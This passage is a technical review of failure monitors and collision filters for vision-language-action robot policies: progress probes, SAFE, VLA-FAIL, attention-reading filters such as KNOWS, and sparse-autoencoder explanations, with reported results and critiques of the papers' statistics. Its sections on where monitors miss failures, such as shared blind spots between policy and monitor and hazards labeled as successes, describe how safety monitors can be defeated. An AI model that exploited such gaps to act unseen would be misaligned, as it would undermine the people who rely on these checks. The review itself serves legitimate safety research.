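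The formula also penalizes slow successes. At the end of a successful run, a perfect probe outputs 0 and the score is T/μ_T − 1, so with δ = 0.15, any success that takes more than 15% longer than average causes a false alarm. A failed run that lasts 300 steps scores at least 0.5 unless the probe's estimate falls below zero. Some of the probe's accuracy may therefore come from elapsed time, and Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report how accurate a timer alone would have been.

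### Results on 600 simulated runs

The simulated test used 300 successful and 300 failed runs of π0.5 on six VLABench tasks. The probe was trained on 300 successful demonstrations, and SAFE was also trained on 300 failed runs. Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates progress from video, was fine-tuned on the same data as SAFE. The middle columns give AUROCs for whole runs, and the next two give the share of failures detected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

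| Monitor | All tasks | New tasks | Caught by halfway | Caught by the end | Time per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.900 | 19% | 64% | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.930 | 0.896 | 8% | 77% | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.923 | 0.859 | 37% | 72% | 0.18 ms |
| FAIL-Detect on activations | 0.904 | 0.634 | – | – | 0.17 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.922 | – | 34% | 72% | 550 ms |

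For the second column, the team trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on the other three, in all 20 combinations. The probe and SAFE-MLP lost little accuracy, while FAIL-Detect's novelty score lost most of its ability to predict failure. A new task looks novel even when it is going well, but the policy apparently represents being half finished in a similar way across these tasks.

The probe does well for a linear function trained without failure data, but such data still help. SAFE-LSTM caught almost twice as many failures as the probe by the halfway point and more by the end. SAFE-MLP was also better at distinguishing individual moments before a failure from those after it, with an AUROC of 0.894 compared with 0.788 for the probe. The probe is faster than SAFE, but this makes no practical difference because both take a tiny fraction of the 76 milliseconds that π0.5 needs to compute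 a chunk.

### Results on 120 real runs

Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested the monitors on a real Franka arm, with ten successes and ten failures on each of six tasks. These AUROCs measure how well each score separates moments after a failure from all other moments. "All" means the monitor trained on all six tasks, and "new" means it did not train on the task in that row.

| Task | Probe, all | Probe, new | SAFE-MLP, all | SAFE-MLP, new | FAIL-Detect on activations, all |
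|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a block | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Lift one of two spoons | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Move an open candy bag | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Move an open coffee bag | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Pour coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Mean of the six | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
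| Average printed in the paper | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The paper's averages for monitors trained on all tasks do not match the individual results. The paper ranks the probe first with an average AUROC of 0.78, but the probe's six results average 0.72, below FAIL-Detect's 0.76. Pooling all the moments before computing the AUROC could explain the mismatch, although the paper calls the column an average across tasks. The averages for new tasks do match the individual results, and the probe clearly leads on those tasks.

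The strangest result is for coffee pouring, where the probe scored 0.26, meaning it ranked most moments the wrong way round. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. But a probe trained without the pouring task scored 0.84 on the same runs, so the activations must have contained a usable signal. With only ten failures per task, chance may also explain part of the difference between the two scores.

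### What action training adds

The team also fitted a progress probe to PaliGemma, the vision-language model underlying π0.5. PaliGemma has not learned to control a robot, but its probe still had an AUROC of 0.88 on the simulated runs, compared with 0.93 for the π0.5 probe. (The paper reports 0.93 in this comparison and 0.909 in the main one, without explaining the difference.) On successful runs, the π0.5 probe explained 83% of the variation in remaining time and the PaliGemma probe explained 69%.

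Most of the signal is therefore available to a model that only interprets images and text. A progress probe may mainly detect how finished the scene looks, so its performance is weak evidence that it detects what the policy predicts its next action will do.

Bhardwaj and colleagues credit the improvement to training on robot actions. They note that a probe on the fine-tuned Robometer, which was trained on robot videos, reached only 0.81. However, Robometer is a different model, and π0.5 was also trained on images from 5,000 demonstrations in the same simulator. Training PaliGemma on those images without the actions would better isolate the effect of the actions.

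### How many alarms would be real

In the earlier example with 5% failures, most of the probe's alarms were false. The table gives the same calculation for 1,000 runs at two other failure rates:

| Runs that fail | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 36 | 45 |
| 1% | about 6 | about 4 | about 50 |

The same monitor becomes less useful as the policy improves, because a smaller share of its alarms are real. If 10% of runs fail, three in five alarms are real. If 1% fail, only about one in nine is, and someone who checks every alarm will soon expect to find nothing wrong. Real alarms outnumber false ones only when 0.64p is greater than 0.05(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that fail, which means more than about 7% of runs must fail.

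Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also catches fewer failures, and the number of calibration runs limits how low a false-alarm rate can be guaranteed. At a 1% failure rate, even a monitor that still caught 64% of failures would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.65% for half its alarms to be real. Guaranteeing that rate with the usual conformal formula takes at least 153 successful calibration runs. The simulated probe had 60, enough for a bound of about 1.6%.

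Whether 50 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Pausing briefly to take another image delays the task only slightly. Calling a person to the robot for 50 false alarms in order to catch six failures is hard to justify, unless those failures are dangerous, such as spilling boiling water.

### Finding when the run went wrong

SAFE's training labels every step of a failed run as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the correct grasp is also labeled a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a recurrent network to locate the failure within a run using only the label for the whole run.

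Their training objective has two parts. For each pair of runs, one failed and one successful, the first part is

max(0, m − highest failed score + highest successful score)

The first part requires the failed run's highest score to exceed the successful run's highest score by a margin m, but does not specify when the highest score occurs. The second part takes the sharpest rise in the failed run's score as the start of the failure, and requires the average score after that point to exceed the average before it by another margin.

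For example, a failed run might have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, while the successful run peaks at 0.3. With m = 1, the first penalty is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training pushes the two peaks further apart. The failed run's scores rise most sharply at the fourth score. They average 0.13 before that point and 0.75 from it onward. This difference exceeds a required margin of 0.2, so it adds no penalty.

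On new simulated tasks, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy was 83% for OpenVLA, 89% for π0 and 71% for π0.5, compared with 78%, 80% and 64% for SAFE-MLP. On a real xArm 6 running π0.5, in tests of 40 runs each, it reached 91% on a new cube task and 97% on a new kitchen task, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE-MLP. Failed runs were longer, and an alarm at any point in one counted as a detection, which may have helped every monitor in the comparison.

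To check Hide-and-Seek's estimates of when failures began, Park and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to mark the start of each failure. Human reviewers agreed with these marks in 91% of their ratings. For OpenVLA, Hide-and-Seek placed the start 41.7% of the way through the run on average, and GPT-5.2 placed it at 40.1%. The averages are close, but early and late errors in individual runs could cancel out. Among the failures it detected, Hide-and-Seek raised its alarm slightly before the marked start on average. SAFE-MLP was late in three of four settings, by as much as 27% of the run.

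These results average over false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%. At 20%, 1,000 runs with ten failures would produce about 198 false alarms.

The score can also help choose an action. Park and colleagues had π0 generate several chunks at each decision and execute the one with the lowest predicted risk of failure. Task success rose from 83.4% to 87.4%. The method makes the policy more competent but isn't a safety filter, since the robot can still hit something when it executes the lowest-scoring chunk.

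### Comparing activations with the training data

VLA-FAIL, developed by Seligmann and colleagues, needs neither failures nor an additional trained network. One of its two detectors measures how unusual the final-layer activations are. For each position in the action chunk, it stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the activations f over the fine-tuning data, and computes the squared Mahalanobis distance:

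d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The distance measures each deviation relative to its normal spread. If the values vary independently, a deviation of 1 adds 100 to the distance when the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.25 when it is 2. The detector uses the largest distance at any position. A flow policy's activations also depend on its starting noise, so the detector runs the network with the same noise every time.

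The other detector uses only actions. Like the single-chunk version of STAC, it compares the overlapping parts of successive chunks, but it divides the difference in gripper position by the range of the planned movement, because a centimetre matters more in a slow, precise motion. Each score is 0.9 times the previous score plus 0.1 times the new difference. One change of plan therefore has little effect, but if successive chunks keep disagreeing, the score takes seven chunks to reach half its full value, or about four seconds with π0.5's stop-and-go timing.

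VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score is too high. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on six real tasks with about 80 runs each. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes what fraction of alarms are correct as the monitor catches more failures. The table gives this area for π0.5, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Chunk consistency | Activation distance | Either alarm | STAC, 32 samples |
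|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Drawer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Cups | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Mixer | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Seligmann and colleagues recommend the combination because neither detector works well on every task. For π0.5, however, the detector that reads no activations had the highest mean, and adding the other detector lowered that mean. The same happened in their larger simulated test. With a second policy, X-VLA, chunk consistency and the combination performed about equally on the real tasks.

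Access to a policy's internals does not guarantee a better alarm, at least when the monitor only measures novelty. Activation distance did help when the robot repeated the same failed action or fell back on a default movement, because successive action chunks can then agree perfectly and comparing them can miss the failure. The whole monitor increases π0.5's computation time only from 77 to 78 milliseconds.

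### Why a score is not an explanation

A high SAFE score could mean that the robot dropped a cup, that the arm froze, or that the scene resembles others in which the policy failed. Each case calls for a different response, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. A progress score is easier to interpret because it measures how far behind the robot is, although it doesn't identify the cause.

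Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover the reason with MIND, a monitor that uses a sparse autoencoder. This network represents activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They give a feature a name, such as "gripper closing next" or "bowl grasped", if that description is true almost every time the feature is active. The name must also hold on runs not used to choose it.

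If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, a camera would show only the failed grasp. MIND attributes the failure to the policy's decision to close too early if the "closing next" feature is active and "gripper near bowl" is not.

Restricting the monitor to named features did not reduce its accuracy. For π0.5 in simulation, the AUROC was 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that read all activations. False alarms fell from 6% to 3% of successful runs. On a real robot, the main versions of both monitors had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.74, but these estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. The operator had stopped failing runs after about two seconds, which left little to detect.

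The explanations were much less accurate than the alarms. A language model turned the active features into a short note, which gave the correct type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A fixed rule applied to the same features did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the list of concepts, which did not cover every phase of a task.

Strengthening a correctly named feature can also have the opposite of the expected effect. When the team forced features to stay active, OpenVLA moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts, but π0.5 moved the opposite way along the named axis. Forcing the feature for motion toward +x to stay active reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The feature predicted the movement accurately, but an engineer who strengthened it to correct the robot would have made the error worse.

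### When policy and monitor share a blind spot

A monitor that reads activations cannot distinguish two scenes that the network represents identically. If the backbone does not detect a clear glass in the arm's path, the activations resemble those for an empty table. The robot moves toward the glass on schedule, and the progress score stays near zero until the collision changes something the network can detect.

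A policy told to hand over a cup might hand over a knife for either of two reasons. It might represent the knife correctly but ignore the instruction. Its activations could then differ from those in a correct run, and a classifier trained on similar mistakes might raise an alarm. If the policy instead represents the knife as a cup, its activations may match those of a safe handover, which would leave the monitor no way to detect the mistake.

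Adding a second monitor on the same activations may not help. In the simulated test, the progress probe missed 36% of failures and SAFE-MLP missed 23%. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss about 8%. If SAFE-MLP missed only failures that the probe also missed, the pair would miss 23%. The overall rates aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. A depth camera or a force sensor is more likely to catch the failures they both miss because its errors have different causes.

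A monitor can miss a hazard that the activations encode, because a run in which the robot bumps someone's arm can still be labeled a success. SAFE's training pushes the failure score toward zero throughout that run, including the moment of contact. The progress probe would learn from the same run that bumping the arm is a normal stage of the task. Developers could label such runs as harmful and train a separate monitor on them, but they would need recordings of the contacts they want to prevent.

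## Using the policy's attention to tell a filter what the target is

A barrier filter that kept the gripper away from every object would also keep it away from the cup it has to pick up. AEGIS, the filter built by Hu and colleagues, avoids this by protecting a single named obstacle. VLPSA removes the objects named in the instruction from its map of obstacles. *Your Model Already Knows* describes KNOWS, a filter that infers the target from the policy's own attention. It lets the gripper touch the object that π0.5 currently attends to most and treats everything else as an obstacle. An error in the attention signal can therefore remove protection from an object, whereas an error in an activation monitor only causes a missed or false alarm.

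### Reading one attention head

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which control how much information each token takes from the others. A head gives every token a query vector q and a key vector k. KNOWS uses the queries of the action tokens and the keys of the image patches to compute the weights

softmax(q·k / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weights form a grid over the camera image. A high weight means that the head passes a lot of information from that patch to the planned action.

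The developers chose the attention head by running π0.5 on four episodes, one for each task in a SafeLIBERO suite, while a filter with exact object positions prevented collisions. They measured how much of each head's attention fell on the target while the robot was reaching and on the destination while it was placing. Head 3 in layer 12 scored highest, and they used it in all the main experiments. The signal was weaker in the wrist camera's image, probably because that camera often cannot see the target from a distance.

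Four episodes provide little data for choosing one head. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) warns that some heads attend strongly to image patches with no content relevant to the task, so high attention to a patch does not show that the model uses its content. The paper tests selected heads by blocking them and comparing the effect with that of blocking random heads in the same layers. The KNOWS experiments include no such test.

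The head in KNOWS only has to predict where the gripper will go, so attention doesn't strictly need to cause the motion. But attention can be a poor predictor if other parts of the network redirect the motion. *STAR* (2026) modified the hidden states of a VLA's action expert, and the attention maps and the share of attention on the task object barely changed.

### Scoring three objects

At the start of an episode, a segmentation network outlines every movable object, and KNOWS uses depth measurements to fit an ellipsoid around each. It then updates the ellipsoids' centres at every control step but keeps their shapes fixed.

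To score the objects, KNOWS projects the ellipsoids onto the camera image and divides each patch's attention according to how much of the patch an object covers. If a patch has a weight of 0.10 and the cup covers 60% of it, the cup receives 0.06. One frame is noisy, so KNOWS adds up the attention m and the visible area A over the last K frames, and computes the density

D = (m₁ + … + m_K) / (A₁ + … + A_K)

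Dividing by area stops a large object from being chosen just because it covers more patches. The object with the highest density becomes the target only if its density exceeds the next highest by at least a threshold δ. The developers chose K and δ by experiment.

Suppose a cup, a cereal box and a knife are on the table, and the totals over three frames are as follows.

| Object | Attention | Area (pixels) | Attention per 1,000 pixels |
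|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.90 | 4,500 | 0.20 |
| Cereal box | 1.20 | 24,000 | 0.05 |
| Knife | 0.12 | 1,500 | 0.08 |

The box has the most attention, but the cup has the highest density. The cup's lead over the knife is 0.12, which exceeds δ = 0.05, so the gripper may touch the cup but must avoid the box and the knife.

If the knife's attention rose to 0.27, its density would be 0.18, only 0.02 below the cup's. KNOWS would then treat all three objects as obstacles. The robot could not pick up the cup until the cup had a clear lead, but a delay is usually less harmful than removing protection from the wrong object.

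Dividing by area also makes small objects easier to select by mistake. In this example, the knife would become the target with a total attention of 0.375, less than half of what the cup received.

The rule exempts at most one object at a time, so once the robot is holding the cup and attention moves to the plate, the rule as published would classify the cup as an obstacle. The paper does not explain how KNOWS handles this.

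### The cost of reading attention

Fast attention software never stores the full set of attention weights, so KNOWS saves the inputs to the chosen layer and recomputes one small grid of weights, which takes 0.8 milliseconds. Matching attention to objects takes another 9.4 milliseconds per control step. Segmentation takes 19.3, updating the objects' positions 9.1, and solving the quadratic program 11.4.

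The total averages 49.3 milliseconds, and a 20 Hz control loop allows 50 per step, so a step only slightly slower than average would miss the deadline. The policy ran on a separate graphics card in this test.

Attention also changes less often than the objects' positions do. KNOWS reads it when the policy computes a new action chunk. In the timing test, the robot executed eight actions per chunk, so KNOWS received new attention values about every 0.4 seconds.

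### Results with static and moving obstacles

The developers tested KNOWS on SafeLIBERO's two static conditions and added a third, in which an obstacle moves from one point to another in 1.5 seconds and then stops. Their baseline, which imitates AEGIS, protects one obstacle. It gets the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updates it.

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which π0.5 completed the task without a collision. The three numbers in each cell are for no filter, the baseline and KNOWS, with 200 episodes each.

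| Suite | Obstacle near the target | Obstacle in the path | Moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 13.5 / 61.0 / 53.0 | 11.0 / 63.5 / 70.0 | 14.5 / 34.0 / 54.5 |
| Object | 14.0 / 73.0 / 70.5 | 25.5 / 80.0 / 69.0 | 44.0 / 40.0 / 70.5 |
| Goal | 5.0 / 82.0 / 81.0 | 29.0 / 36.5 / 52.0 | 9.0 / 9.5 / 63.5 |
| Long | 13.5 / 36.5 / 35.0 | 14.5 / 42.5 / 24.0 | 18.0 / 18.5 / 34.5 |

With moving obstacles, KNOWS did better than the baseline in every suite. Average safe success rose from 25.5% to 55.8%, and the average collision rate fell from 70.8% to 26.9%. The 43% improvement in the paper's abstract is this drop in collision rate, measured in percentage points.

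With static obstacles, KNOWS did worse than the baseline in six of eight comparisons. The largest gap was on long tasks with an obstacle in the path, where safe success was 24.0% with KNOWS and 42.5% with the baseline. The robot also collided more often, in 39.5% of episodes with KNOWS and 14.0% with the baseline, so excessive caution cannot fully explain this result.

### Tracking or attention?

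Unlike KNOWS, the baseline does not track obstacles or read attention, and it protects only one object. No ablation tests these differences separately, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement comes from attention.

Tracking probably explains much of it. When an obstacle moves, its position changes but its identity doesn't, so a filter could identify it once and then follow it. Agarwal did this with optical flow and no access to the policy's attention, and the robot had fewer collisions than with a fixed ellipsoid. The two versions also used different prompts for detecting the hazard, so tracking may not account for the whole difference. The update rate mattered little when the hazard moved at 5 centimetres per second. Collision rates stayed between 22.8% and 24.8% whether the tracker updated 20 times a second or once a second.

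The static tests are a rough check of whether attention itself helps, because tracking contributes little when nothing moves. Across those eight comparisons, safe success averaged 56.8% with KNOWS and 59.4% with the baseline, so attention brought no visible gain. However, the baseline had exact positions from the simulator, which could have hidden a small benefit.

A fairer test would compare two filters with the same tracker and protected objects, one that gets the target from the policy's attention and one that gets it from the instruction. Attention should help most when the target changes during the task, as it does in the long tasks. KNOWS had its lowest safe success on those tasks in all three conditions, but they also give the robot more opportunities to fail.

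The paper calls its barrier a "practical safety margin rather than a formal collision-free certificate". The reason it gives is that it merges two conditions, one for each side of a separating plane, into a single value:

h = n·(c_R − c_O) − √(nᵀQ_R n) − √(nᵀQ_O n)

Here n is the plane's normal, c_R and c_O are the centres of the gripper's and the obstacle's ellipsoids, and the square roots measure how far each ellipsoid extends along n. This merger is less of a problem than the paper suggests. If h is positive, a gap separates the ellipsoids along n, and a plane can be placed in it to divide them.

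Other approximations are more serious. The filter's linear estimate of how h will change leaves out the obstacle's own motion. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something. If no command satisfies the constraints, KNOWS stops the arm. This is a better default than the one in Agarwal's filter, but a moving obstacle can still hit a stopped arm.

### Attention as a warning of failure

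The developers also tested whether the same head could predict failure. They recorded its attention in 80 episodes of long tasks, 44 successful and 36 failed, without using it to control the filter. Attention was most informative early in an episode, before the robot picked up the first object or during the first third of the episode, whichever was shorter. In that period, the density of attention on the target predicted success with an AUROC of 0.89, and the total attention on the target did so with an AUROC of 0.93. Over whole episodes, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.78.

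Early attention on the destination, which the robot did not need yet, had an AUROC of only 0.55. The signal therefore depends on which object the policy attends to, not only on how concentrated its attention is. But if harder tasks also draw weaker attention, the score may partly be separating hard tasks from easy ones rather than detecting mistakes. The developers give no false-alarm rate for a fixed threshold.

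Computing this score also requires knowing the correct target. The entropy (spread) of the attention needs no such knowledge, but its AUROC was 0.76.

*Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (Jeong, Zhu et al., 2026) uses entropy to detect when a mobile robot leaves its route. The robot's policy, NaVILA, takes instructions for walking through a building and has 1,024 attention heads. In some heads, attention moves from the beginning of the instruction to the end as the robot progresses. The team selected three of these heads whose focus changed strongly when the robot went off course.

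The monitor averages the entropy E of the three heads and compares it with the average over the previous ten steps:

R_t = E_t / mean(E_(t−10), …, E_(t−1))

It raises an alarm if R_t stays above 0.95 for nine steps in a row. Jeong and colleagues describe a high R as a sudden spread of attention, but because the threshold is below 1, attention that stays about as wide as before can also trigger the alarm.

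In buildings from the training data, the monitor detected 44.6% of the episodes in which the robot left its route and raised false alarms in 11.7% of normal episodes. In new buildings, it detected 41.9%, with false alarms in 9.6%. A simple check for whether the robot had stopped moving detected 24.5% in the training buildings and 29.6% in the new ones. It also raised fewer false alarms (4.8% and 5.9%), so some of the difference in detection may come from where each threshold was set.

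This is useful for noticing a wrong turn, but too slow to prevent a collision. NaVILA makes about 0.3 decisions per second on the team's robot, so nine steps take about 30 seconds. After an alarm, a separate learned controller drives the robot back to the last position the monitor classified as safe. In simulated tests among obstacles, that controller reached its goal in 87.3% of episodes and collided in 10.6%, so the fallback needs its own protection. Jeong and colleagues also warn that NaVILA may repeat its mistake after the robot returns, because moving the robot back does not correct the policy's internal context.

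### When the policy heads for the wrong object

Attention can show which object the policy is heading for, but not whether the user asked for that object. If the user asks for the cup and the policy attends to the knife, KNOWS lets the gripper touch the knife but not the cup. A more accurate head makes this error more consistent, because KNOWS allows contact with the object the head identifies as the policy's target.

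VLAs often make this kind of mistake when an instruction conflicts with a familiar scene. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept scenes from the training data unchanged but asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, π0.5 headed for the original target in 86.5% of trials and the requested one in 13.0%. On a real robot, the figures were 80.8% and 10.8%. Three other policies, including two world-action models, headed for the original target in more than 96% of simulated trials.

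Probes on π0.5's instruction tokens identified the requested object almost perfectly, so the policy had at least partly processed the new instruction. But in one example, when Jiang and colleagues changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, attention from the words naming the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked that up. A probe that correctly identifies the requested object therefore may not predict what the robot will do. KNOWS uses attention from the action tokens instead, which this example did not test.

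These tests are deliberately difficult, because training had paired each scene with one target. The effect was smaller but still large on a second benchmark, in which Fang, Feng and colleagues (*When Vision Overrides Language*, 2026) gave π0.5 alternative instructions in familiar scenes. The gripper touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the object from the training task in 65.6%. On one set of tasks, removing that training object from the scene raised contact with the requested one from 39.3% to 68.5%.

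Fang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the instruction's influence. Their method computes one action with the instruction and another from vision alone, then exaggerates the difference between them:

a = a_vision + ω·(a_instruction − a_vision)

Setting ω above 1 gives the instruction more influence than it has in the original policy. With a separately trained vision-only policy, this raised the share of trials in which the robot touched the requested object from 30.8% to 46.3%.

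The published tests of KNOWS provide little evidence about this hazard. SafeLIBERO adds obstacles to tasks that π0.5 learned in training, so the familiar target is normally also the requested one. A better test would use instructions that name an unfamiliar target and count how often the filter exempted the wrong object. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) separately records whether the robot grasped any object and whether it grasped the requested one, and these measures would suit such a test.

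### Checking the target against the instruction

A safer filter would exempt an object only if both the policy's attention and the instruction identified it. For "put the cup on the plate", a separate language model would list the cup and the plate, and a detector would find them in the image. If the policy attended to the knife, which isn't on the list, the filter would treat everything as an obstacle. The robot would then stall or ask for help instead of picking up the knife.

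With such a list, attention matters less because a filter could exempt the cup and the plate throughout the task without reading the policy, much as VLPSA does. The filter could still use attention to identify which of the two the robot needs now, so that the plate stays protected while the gripper reaches for the cup. The check would also fail if the detector mistook the knife for the cup. Agarwal found a related error in 6 of 624 simulated episodes, in which a vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name for the hazard and the filter protected a different object.

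*OGAM* describes a monitor that makes a similar comparison. A language model picks out the objects named in the instruction, and the monitor tracks how much of the policy's attention falls on them, on the strongest competing object, on the remaining objects and on the gripper. It compares this pattern over time with that of a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if the pattern keeps deviating.

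In simulation, OGAM stopped 87% to 100% of failed episodes for four VLAs and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful ones. It stopped all 11 failures for π0.5, but a sample that small is consistent with a miss rate of up to 24%. In most of the failures OGAM missed, the policy attended to the right object but failed to grasp it.

The simplest version of the check, which used only the share of attention on the named objects, was much weaker and detected between 40% and 82% of failures. A version that applied the same comparison to the robot's actions, without using attention, detected between 72% and 100%, including all 11 of π0.5's failures. Attention gave better results on two of the four policies, but much of the information was also available without looking inside the network.

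OGAM's rule needs at least five seconds before it can stop the robot, and the gripper may already have reached the knife by then. A filter that checks the target before exempting it doesn't have this delay.

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, also found little advantage in access to the model's internals. They changed OpenVLA's instruction partway through simulated tasks and used an internal probe to detect when the robot did not follow the new one. The probe had an AUROC of 0.88 when comparing runs within the same pair of tasks. A second probe, given only the camera image and the instruction, reached 0.87, a difference within the margin of error.

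Instructions that forbid something need particular care. When Srivastava and Aqlan told OpenVLA not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 95 of 120 runs. Their internal goal monitor flagged all 95, but it also flagged the other 25, in which the robot had stalled, so it did no better than an alarm triggered by the word "not". A filter that only matched names would make a worse mistake, because "do not touch the knife" names the knife and could lead the filter to stop treating it as an obstacle. The language model that reads the instruction must separate permitted objects from forbidden ones, and the filter must keep the forbidden ones as obstacles even when the policy attends to them.

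## Reading expected state changes from OpenVLA's activations

OpenVLA, like π0.5, learns to copy recorded actions, but it may also have learned to predict their effects. A monitor that could read these predictions might stop the robot before a bad outcome. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for such predictions by fitting probes to the policy's activations. These probes estimate how the scene will change, unlike the progress probe, which estimates how much of a task remains.

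### Predicting the change in the scene

OpenVLA's vision encoder turns each patch of the camera image into a list of numbers. Molinari and colleagues average these lists into a single embedding e_t, which summarizes the scene at step t. Their probes predict how the embedding changes over the next K steps:

Δe = e_(t+K) − e_t

The probes predict the change from e_t to e_(t+1) because consecutive images are nearly identical. A probe that copied e_t would predict e_(t+1) almost perfectly without any information about motion.

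The team used 400 episodes from the LIBERO dataset, 100 from each of its four suites, with 66,931 steps in total. They averaged OpenVLA's activations over token positions at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30. For each layer, they fitted a linear probe and a small two-layer network, using the first 70% of the data for training and the last 15% for testing.

The table gives the R² of the best probe on the test data. R² is the share of the variation in the target that the predictions explain.

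| Suite | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

With an R² of 0.09, the probe's typical error is only about 5% smaller than if it always predicted the average change, compared with 43% smaller for an R² of 0.67. The AEGIS experiments ran at 20 steps per second, so one step lasts 50 milliseconds and 30 steps last 1.5 seconds. The probes are therefore weakest over the short intervals in which a collision filter has to act.

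Molinari and colleagues attribute the rise to noise, which hides the small changes between neighbouring frames. The repetitiveness of the tasks may also contribute. If the robot has just grasped a soup can and every can goes into the basket, the scene 1.5 seconds later is fairly predictable from the stage of the task.

Averaging over the image can also hide a hazard. If a glass covers 3 of 256 patches, knocking it over changes about 1% of the inputs to the average directly. A probe could have a high R² and still miss the glass falling over.

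### What the baselines rule out

A probe might learn the dynamics from the recordings instead of decoding them from the policy's activations. To check this, Molinari and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the embeddings e_t, which are the inputs to OpenVLA's language-model layers. The probes trained on activations did better than those trained on embeddings for every suite and horizon.

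However, those probes could also use the embeddings, and at 10 and 30 steps the best one always did. The comparison therefore shows that activations add information to the averaged image embeddings, but that information may not be knowledge of dynamics. Averaging the embeddings discards much of the information about where things are, whereas OpenVLA's layers combine the patches before the team averages their activations. Some of the advantage could therefore come from the activations describing the present scene better.

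A stronger control would be the vision-language model that OpenVLA started from, before it learned any robot actions. Bhardwaj and colleagues made this comparison for π0.5's progress probe and found most of the signal in the model π0.5 started from. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence for OpenVLA. Linear probes predicted eventual success from 311,719 frames of simulated runs, with an R² of 0.76 using OpenVLA's activations and 0.69 using the image encoder DINOv2, which was never trained to control a robot. Even a random projection reached 0.56.

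Molinari and colleagues also ran permutation tests, refitting each probe 100 times to randomly shuffled targets to check whether it still predicted anything. Of the 128 combinations of layer, probe type, horizon and suite, 123 had a positive R², and all 123 passed. The results are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but passing doesn't show that a probe predicts well, since one with an R² of 0.09 can pass as easily as one with 0.67.

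The third comparison used an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, whose activations sometimes predicted the change less well than the embeddings did. This suggests that the activations gained the extra information during training on robot data. But their advantage over the embeddings was also smaller in versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO, which supplied the test tasks. If the policy relied on these predictions to act well, we would expect them to be at least as clear after fine-tuning.

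The paper also includes a theorem that a linear readout can recover how a system evolves, given unlimited data and infinitely many suitable features. The theorem applies to any features that meet its conditions, so it cannot show that OpenVLA's 4,096 activations per layer contain the dynamics.

### From a probe to a veto

Molinari and colleagues propose using the probe in a monitor that works in four steps:

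1. A probe on a middle layer predicts the change Δe.
2. A sparse autoencoder splits the predicted change into features that people can name.
3. The monitor locates each feature in the image. If the robot is about to pick up a mug, the "mug" feature should weaken in the patches showing the table and strengthen in those showing the arm.
4. A person or a rule checks whether the predicted change is acceptable and matches the proposed action, and vetoes the action if not.

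A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network behind the MIND monitor, learns its features without labels. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, use a common design:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc·x))

x̂ = W_dec·z

Here x is a normalized list of activations and z holds the strength of each feature. TopK keeps only the largest values, such as 100 out of 2,048, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices so that x̂ closely matches x. Each column of W_dec is then one feature's direction in activation space.

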